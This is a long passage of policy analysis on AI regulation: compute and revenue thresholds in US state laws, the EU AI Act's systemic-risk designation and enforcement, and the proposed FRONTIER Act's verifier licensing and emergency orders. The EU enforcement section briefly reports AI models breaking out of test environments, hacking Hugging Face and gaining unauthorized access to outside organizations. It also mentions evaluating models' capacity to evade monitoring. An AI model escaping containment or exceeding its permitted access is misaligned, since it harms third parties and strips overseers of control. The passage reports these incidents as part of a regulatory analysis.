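A compute threshold is clear only to the developer, which alone has the records needed to calculate a model's compute. The transparency reports need not include that figure, and laboratories usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 notes in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outside estimates can be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for its Opus 4 models, and now thinks that several of them were under 10^26. If a developer undercounts, the state will probably find out only from a whistleblower, whom the California and Illinois laws protect, or by choosing to investigate that developer.

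A developer also has legal ways to stay under the line:

- *Distillation.* A developer can train a large model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a cheaper one for sale. The large model still counts, so the developer has to report on the risks of using it internally, but the model it sells may need no transparency report. The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025 also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The final version dropped that clause.
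- *Splitting the work.* California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the line. If Alder did the first 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company did the other 3 × 10^25, the model would be over the line and arguably neither company would be a frontier developer. The laws combine affiliates' revenue but do not expressly combine their computing, so somebody may try this with two subsidiaries. A court would probably see through it.
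- *Low revenue.* A startup with billions in funding and few sales is not a large developer. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty provisions apply only to large developers, so the startup has to report a critical safety incident but faces no fine under them if it doesn't.

New York removed one opportunity for creative accounting by dropping a compute-cost requirement. An earlier definition, described by the law firm Jones Walker, also required a compute cost of more than $100 million, and that cost depends on whether a developer rents or owns its chips and how it prices them.

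Better records would help more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every computing job, with its chip time and purpose, in a database that auditors can check. The paper suggests that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tries to cheat. The proposal is meant to measure how much computing a company spends on improving its models, rather than the total for one model, but similar logs could support both. With a 6 percent error, an auditor could still confirm that Alder's model is over the threshold, since 1.1 × 10^26 less 6 percent is 1.03 × 10^26. Officials in New York and Illinois can already decide what information goes into the disclosure statement, so they could probably start by asking for the count.

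### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had used considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so these models fall below 10^26 operations even under the state laws' broad counting rule.

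Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under all three laws. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and Nesov guesses that Fable and Mythos used more than 10^26 operations while Opus 4.5 through 4.8 used less. One model above the threshold makes the company a frontier developer, but the required risk summaries cover only its frontier models. Anthropic therefore may not have had to publish a transparency report for several of the strongest models on the market. A rival that trained only models below the threshold would have no obligations under these laws.

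The drift will continue if developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take between 2.5 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could therefore cover many unremarkable models while missing some of the dangerous ones.

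McCandlish argues that rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He said that relying only on the threshold of 10^26 operations had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Kaplan proposes combining tests of a model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and the share of AI research it does, and placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but someone must choose the tests and judge the results, which brings back the problems of the NSA's benchmark.

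The events of 2026 don't really show that the drift has already pushed officials back to open-ended powers. SB 53 was in force when Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos, and if Nesov is right, both models were above its threshold. But SB 53 is a state law and included no power to stop a model, so a better threshold would not have changed Commerce's options. The drift matters more for the future, because an official who learns that the developer of a dangerous model owes the state no report has one more argument for a power without a threshold.

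A lower threshold would answer that argument temporarily. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 operations for large developers, a number the European Union already uses. If computing needs keep falling three- to fourfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset the decline for 20 to 25 months.

David Sacks objects that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and favor rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the cutoff about 100 times below the computing used for leading models. Four days after his remarks, Kaplan's disclosure made that gap look much smaller, at least for Anthropic. The concern about startups is fair, and the states' revenue threshold partly addresses it, since a company with under $500 million in revenue would face only the lighter duties.

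### Aiming a number

A legislator who knows that Alder used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and Birch 4 × 10^25 can write a neutral-looking law that covers only Alder. He can do the same with revenue, which is easier to find out.

Louisiana did something similar to its newspapers in 1934, when it imposed a 2 percent tax on the advertising receipts of publications that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Twelve of the thirteen newspapers above that threshold had opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. Four competing dailies fell just below it. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the tax as "a deliberate and calculated device in the guise of a tax" to limit the circulation of information.

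The opinion relied on the history of taxes on the press and on the form of this one, and never mentioned Long. The Court went further in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), striking down a tax on paper and ink without any evidence of a hostile motive. That tax exempted the first $100,000 of purchases each year, so it fell on only a few publishers. Those cases protect the press, however, and courts usually accept thresholds in ordinary business regulation if they can think of a sensible reason for them. To rely on the press cases, an AI developer would have to persuade a judge that the law burdened its speech.

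A 2021 Florida law restricting how social media companies moderate posts combined a size threshold with an exemption. It applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users, but exempted any company that owned a theme park, including Disney. A federal judge blocked most of the law, citing officials' complaints about the platforms' supposed liberal bias, and the state's lawyers could not justify the theme-park exemption when he asked. The legislature repealed that exemption in 2022, weeks after Disney criticized another Florida law. The appeals court upheld most of the injunction but refused to examine the legislators' motives, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not considered the law's full range of applications. A developer that sues over a suspicious threshold should therefore expect to argue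 from the text of the law, not from legislators' statements.

The 10^26 compute threshold could not have been designed around a particular company's model, because no publicly known model had reached it when President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order. SB 1047 and SB 53 later adopted it. The revenue threshold is more open to suspicion because California's legislators could guess in 2025 which developers were above $500 million. But they explained in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they acknowledged that such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

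New York's exemptions look worse because they favor local institutions for no stated safety reason. The act excludes academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York, but not at those in other states. It also excludes by name the Empire AI consortium, a state-supported research computing project. These exemptions probably matter little for now, since few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

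Secrecy about compute has made it hard to aim the compute threshold at particular companies, and Kaplan's disclosure makes it easier. McCandlish thinks that lowering the threshold to 10^25 would now cover more Claude models than most rivals' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The change is unlikely to be seen as an attack on Anthropic, since Anthropic asked for it. Sacks suspects a different target. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which has the same threshold, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If a legislator hostile to Anthropic had proposed 10^25 the day after Kaplan's post, people would have suspected that it was aimed at Anthropic.

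Legislators could avoid much of this by deciding how the threshold will change before they know whom each new number will cover. A statute that divided it by three every year would set it at 10^26 in 2026 and about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, without any official or legislator choosing the new figure. The rate could easily be wrong. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text, one measure of progress, four to ten times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years, although their tested abilities have not sped up as much. The legislature would still have to revisit the schedule from time to time, and a developer could then ask why it had done so.

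## The EU's compute presumption and power to designate

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, though the developer may try to prove otherwise. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, may also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. This power lets officials reach a small but dangerous model, which California's attorney general cannot do, but it also lets them single out one company's model by name.

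### How a model comes under the rules

The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Compute is therefore evidence of these capabilities, not the legal test. A developer whose model matches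 the most advanced ones with less compute is supposed to report itself, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it didn't.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It may attach arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Those arguments must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model could submit poor test scores, but arguing that the company is small would not help. The burden of proof is on the developer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

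The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, has a very similar presumption, and companies have sometimes overcome it. After a five-month investigation, the Commission accepted in February 2024 that Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services should not be subject to the law's main duties.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure and the criteria for designation by delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Officials in the three states have no such power. As of July 27, 2026, the official text still had the original threshold.

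### Annex XIII, criterion by criterion

When the Commission considers designating a model, it must take into account seven criteria in an annex to the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. Suppose Birch trains a new model with 6 × 10^24 operations, 40 percent below the threshold. Birch feeds 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) through a network with 400 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times active parameters times tokens, which gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24.

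| Criterion | Measurable or a matter of judgment? | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Measurable, but no figure counts as high | 400 billion, 50 billion active |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size is measurable, quality is judgment | 20 trillion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | Measurable from the developer's records | 6 × 10^24 operations |
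| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Types are measurable, the state of the art is judgment | Text and code |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Scores are measurable, the choice and weight of tests are judgment | Equal to the best models at hacking, average elsewhere |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | Measurable, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | 12,000 business users |
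| (g) Number of registered end users | Measurable, but no figure counts as high | 3 million |

Criteria (a), (b) and (c) provide largely overlapping evidence because, by the rule of thumb, parameters and data together roughly determine compute. A model just below the threshold will usually look just below it on all three. Officials also have some choice in how they present a model's size. One who wants Birch's model to sound large can cite 400 billion parameters, and one who doesn't can cite 50 billion.

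Criterion (d) matters most for unusual models. The annex mentions biological sequences as an example, and a model that designs proteins could be dangerous at a level of compute that would be ordinary for a chatbot. Birch's model handles text and code, so how the criterion applies to it depends on what the Commission considers state of the art for those, and the annex doesn't give a figure.

The case for designating Birch rests mainly on criterion (e), since its model matches the best models at hacking. But this criterion leaves the Commission the same choices about tasks, tools and attempts that the NSA has in its classified test. A European Commission Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists "scaffolding", the software and tools around a model, as one way a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk, so Birch's score could depend partly on tools the testers supply.

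Criterion (f) is the only one with a decisive numerical threshold, and it measures popularity. With 12,000 business users, Birch's model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market, regardless of its capabilities. With 9,000, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still argue that the model has a high impact. Officials may have to decide whether a business that reaches the model through a cloud reseller counts as registered. The user count in (g) adds little because it has no threshold.

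The annex doesn't rank the criteria or say how many a model must meet. Suppose Alder also has a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, with 12,000 business users but average scores on all tests. The Commission could designate Birch for its model's hacking ability and leave Alder alone, which seems right. It could instead designate only Alder, citing its model's reach, and either decision would refer to a criterion in the law. The criteria still limit discretion far better than the word "manipulate" in the Pentagon's statute, because a court can compare the Commission's stated reason with the facts about both companies. The Commission would reduce the remaining discretion by publishing its order of priorities before it considers a particular model. Its research service has made a start, with six expert reports on compute thresholds and ways of categorizing models (European Commission (2025)).

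### The checks on designation

The Act created a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Under *Article 90*, it may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must give reasons. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 members if all seats are filled. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, starting once the panel has supplied everything the office asks for.

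The panel can prompt a designation but can't block one, since the Commission may also act on its own initiative. It therefore protects better against officials who ignore a dangerous model than against officials who target a harmless one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on panel alerts for the year from August 2025, before its own enforcement powers began. The Commission didn't appoint the experts until June 2026, ten months into that year. No alert has become public so far.

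The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a developer to a hearing before an individual decision that harms it, and to written reasons. Neither right comes with a timetable for designations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed procedures only for model evaluations and fines. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers can normally see the rest of the evidence. Neither the developer nor its lawyers have a right to see the Commission's internal documents, where evidence of a grudge would be. Anthropic won in California partly because it could read Michael's memo.

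The same regulation gives the Commission an emergency power to order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must find an apparent violation of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This power is narrower than the one Commerce used in June, because the developer must seem to have broken a rule that already applied to it. But the regulation doesn't specify when such an order expires or mention a hearing beforehand. The Commission also has five years to impose a fine, and each information request restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. An investigation could therefore last longer than most models stay on sale.

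A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The best guide to how long a case takes is ByteDance's challenge to its designation under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued in November 2023. The court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024 and ruled against the company in July, eight months after it sued, even though the case was fast-tracked. Whether or not it sues, an AI developer can ask the Commission to reassess its designation, but only six months or more after the designation and only for reasons that have arisen since. The Commission has no deadline for replying.

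The EU principle of equal treatment requires an objective justification for treating comparable companies differently. A company claiming unequal treatment doesn't have to prove a bad motive, which American law requires under *Armstrong*. But the EU courts have long held that nobody can rely on an unlawful favor done to somebody else. If the Commission wrongly spares Alder, Birch can't use that to avoid a designation it deserves.

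### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, as planned. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay these powers, as 高 explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

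On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients but said the requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Skipping those developers is a sensible way to use a small staff. In June the AI Office had just over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But an outsider cannot check which companies have been in "close dialogue" with the Commission, and a company on friendly terms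 with officials would have more of it.

The AI Office has scrutinized OpenAI and Anthropic most closely. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

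The dispute is about whether the Act applies at all. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that it exempts research and testing, which is what both companies were doing. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached another company's servers. The companies could reply that they never intended the model to get there, and "real-world conditions" seems to have been written for deliberate field trials. No court has ruled on this.

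*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman raised the possibility in September of recalling models. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a recall, restriction or fine under the rules for general-purpose models, and no known designation of a model below the threshold. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires. Such a list would be an easy check on favoritism, like the lists of filers in New York and Illinois.

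The Commission has so far treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, for a reason anyone can verify. But it learned of both incidents from the companies' own disclosures, and it would not have questioned a laboratory that said nothing about a similar escape. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute. This capacity would make enforcement fairer as well as stricter.

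### Credit for signing the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that describes ways to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers can rely on the Code to show compliance, and those that don't must do so by other adequate means (the text is in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

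In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission promises "increased trust" to companies that sign the Code of Practice. It will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

Most of this seems fair. The Commission announced the advantage beforehand, any developer can get it by signing, and the Act requires the Commission to consider Code commitments when setting fines. Officials also have a practical reason to ask a non-signatory more questions, since its safety measures won't follow a format they already know.

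The problem is that companies get credit for promising to follow the Code, whether or not they do. If Alder signs the Code and neglects it while Birch refuses to sign but follows all its recommendations, Birch will probably still get more questions. Refusing can also be a form of criticism. When Meta declined to sign, it said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and some people would see a later investigation of Meta as punishment for saying so. The Commission could address this by tying the credit to verified compliance and publishing how many requests go to signatories and non-signatories. The little evidence available suggests that signing doesn't make a company immune, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, though the Commission could hardly have ignored them after such public incidents.

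### Do EU digital rules single out American firms?

In August 2025 President Trump wrote that Europe's digital laws were designed to harm American technology companies and "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". Stan reported that he threatened tariffs again after the Commission fined Google in July 2026. The Commission answers that its rules apply to every company doing business in the EU, and has pointed to its cases against AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all Chinese-owned at the time.

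By the end of 2025 the Commission had fined Apple (€500 million) and Meta (€200 million) under the Digital Markets Act, and X (€120 million) under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. All three companies are American. The two Digital Markets Act fines are weak evidence of biased enforcement, because that law then covered only seven companies, six of them American-owned. Two picked at random would both have been American 71 percent of the time (6/7 × 5/6). Critics have a better argument about how legislators chose which companies to cover. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who steered the Digital Markets Act through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times that it should concentrate on the five biggest companies and perhaps Alibaba, and should not add a European one just to please President Biden.

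The 10^25 threshold raises the same question. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission said that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the first companies above it were American. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that the French company Mistral passed the threshold in 2024, and several Chinese developers probably have too. A fixed threshold that a European firm can cross within a year is a poor way to target American companies.

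Designation would be better grounds for a complaint of bias against American companies, because the Commission could designate an American model below the threshold and leave a similar French model alone. It hasn't done so. The rules for the scientific panel might add to American suspicions, since at least four-fifths of its members must be nationals of the EU or three associated countries, and only two of the current 60 are American. But members sit as individuals, must publish their interests and cannot have contracts with AI developers that could affect their independence.

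The Commission could also be too lenient. It both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, and the AI Office is one of its own departments, without the independence of a central bank. If officials dropped an inquiry into an American laboratory to avoid a tariff, they would issue no decision explaining why, and a competitor such as Mistral would have little chance of persuading a court to reopen the inquiry.

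## Bills in Congress on licensing and emergency orders

The European Commission has a law written for AI models, but American officials acted against Anthropic in 2026 under statutes that Congress wrote to address sabotage and exports. Two House bills introduced in July would create federal emergency powers for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for a limited time, and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to shut one down. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and three senators have been negotiating another bill. As published or reported, none of these would require developers to get approval before every release, which people have proposed since at least 2023.

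### Approval before release

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how a licensing system could work. A developer might need approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access over the internet. The paper uses three American agencies as examples. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials and continues to monitor it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear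 Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a separate license to run it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, such features might include keeping a model on computers with no outside connection.

In all three systems, the company has to show that its product is safe. This is the main argument for licensing AI, because the evidence about a new model is usually thin, and a licensing law keeps a model off the market while its safety is in doubt. The same requirement would also help an official who wanted to hurt Alder.

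The Constitution limits licensing most clearly when it applies to speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the U.S. Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short fixed time, and to go to court and bear the burden of proof if they wanted to stop a film. Whether an AI law would have to meet those conditions depends on how much of a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but not the weights. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged the requirement that he get an export license to publish an encryption program. He won, but the appeals court limited its ruling to source code that people read, and the case ended without a binding decision.

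They conclude that courts would probably uphold a licensing system with good procedures, but only if Congress created it, since judges would not let an agency claim such a large power under an old statute. They expect classifying AI research to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### Why silence costs more than a fine

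Before fining a company, an official generally has to name a violation, give the company a hearing and prove his case, and the company keeps selling in the meantime. Under a licensing law, an official can harm a company by not acting on its application. Suppose Alder expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model. A 60-day delay would cost it $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the largest fine in California's law, and Birch may pick up the customers.

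The official has signed nothing, so Alder has no decision to challenge. A federal judge can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but judges tend to accept a plausible account of a backlog. Alder's due process claim would also be weak, because the Constitution gives more protection to a license somebody already holds than to one an agency has never granted. It would help if regulators spelled out when a laboratory becomes entitled to develop its model, as Mark and Scher advise.

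A pending application also gives the applicant a reason to avoid criticizing officials, and that reason returns when it needs a license for its next model. Broadcast licensing offers many examples of this. A refusal is a little better for the applicant than no decision, because it usually comes with reasons that a court can review.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill number. Most of its duties resemble those in the three state laws it would displace, but it sorts developers mainly by spending. The tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) work like this:

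| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register with Commerce |
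| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past 36 months | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to research spending spares startups. The spending test also closes most of the gap that lets a well-funded company with low sales escape the state laws' heavier duties. The bill counts affiliates' spending regardless of how accountants classify it. Officials would still have to decide how much of a cloud company's payroll counts as AI development.

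A company that meets the bill's spending test is covered only if it has also started a model above 10^26 operations. Kaplan's December disclosure showed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer.

The under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new official, could raise all of these numbers by regulation but not lower them. She would have to take public comments, wait at least 180 days after publishing the final rule, and apply the new number only to later obligations. Every two years she would have to review the thresholds and publish her reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged.

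This takes away one way of punishing a company. She cannot lower the top line to $8 billion to catch Alder if Alder has spent $9 billion. But she can still help a company by raising the line. If Birch has spent $11 billion, moving the line to $12 billion frees it from the verifier. She would have to defend the change in public, and other companies near the line would benefit too, so raising it is a fairly poor way to favor one company.

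The harm to safety is larger. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds covering the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill does not let her, so the 10^26 line would miss more of the best models every year until Congress amended it.

### Licensing the verifiers

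The FRONTIER Act would not require a license to release a model, but it would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the under secretary. That organization would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is so open that two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model.

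Some of the discretion therefore moves to the under secretary. To license a verifier, she must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. She must revoke a license if she finds that technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, or that the models it assessed fell short. An under secretary who disliked Alder could not refuse its model, but she could threaten the license of the firm that assesses it. She could also demand extra assessments of Alder at any time if she thinks them necessary to check earlier findings or monitor changes in risk.

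The license is valuable to a verifier because it gives near-total immunity from lawsuits if a model the verifier assessed causes a catastrophe. A verifier keeps its license after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, so its safest course is to recommend many fixes. That may be good for safety, but a verifier that knows which developer is out of favor could recommend more fixes to that developer than to others.

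Still, this is a much weaker power than the power to license models. A critical report wouldn't by itself stop a release. Alder could switch verifiers if there are several, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the market was working. The bill leaves license decisions open to ordinary court review, so the under secretary would need reasons that hold up there. Developers would also have to publish redacted assessments within 30 days, so outsiders could compare how verifiers treated Alder and Birch. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, and praised its auditing provisions.

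The weak point is the under secretary's own position. The commerce secretary would appoint her without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. A post on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, traces this to an earlier draft that gave the same duties to a director appointed by the secretary. It may be a drafting slip, but it matters because nothing in the text protects her from being dismissed over her licensing decisions. Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the sponsors also dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report an incident to the under secretary confidentially but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

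Enforcement is better protected against favoritism. If the U.S. attorney general ignored Birch's violations, a state attorney general who had opted into the system could sue. But a federal suit would block or suspend the state's case on the same violations, and the state could proceed only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. A friendly U.S. attorney general might therefore protect Birch by suing it and settling on lenient terms.

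### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the same harm as in the state laws, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm could be years away.

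The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If he thought there was no time for that, he would have to explain why in writing. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. He could then issue a final order, which would need a written finding with the factual basis and the main reasons, and would lapse after 90 days. He could renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

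Each order would have to state what the developer must do, or what must change, for the secretary to lift it, and he would have to lift it once those conditions were met. That would have been an improvement on Commerce's approach in June 2026, when it announced no conditions at first and then obtained commitments about future models. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days.

The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The secretary would have to hand over everything he relied on, prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order, and decide within 30 days. The bill is right to put the burden of proof on the secretary, but he would be judging his own order through a hearing officer he could choose, and the bill expressly says he does not need the under secretary's agreement. Before making a final finding, he would have to apply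 any technical methods he has published for judging such risks, which gives him a reason not to publish any.

No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If he let the provisional order lapse instead, no court would ordinarily review it, and Alder would have lost up to 45 days of sales. He could not then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

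The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. That may not cover Alder's complaint, which would be that this particular order punished its speech. The Supreme Court requires very clear wording before it reads a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but sponsors who worry about retaliation should name it in the text. Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington could set it aside as arbitrary and capricious and would have to expedite the case.

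The bill does almost nothing about a secretary who refuses to act. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to him within 72 hours, and he may ignore the referral. His twice-yearly report to Congress must list the orders he issued, but it need not list the referrals he turned down. Requiring him to list those too, with a sentence explaining each refusal, would take little work and would expose a secretary who acts on every referral about one company and none about another.

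### Would the exclusive-means clause have protected Anthropic?

Section 8 also contains the most direct attempt in any of these bills to deal with substitute powers. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to suspend, restrict or put conditions on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any such action taken another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

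The clause would not have stopped the Pentagon's label. Hegseth and Michael said they could not trust Anthropic as a supplier, which is a different ground from a risk that Claude would help cause mass casualties.

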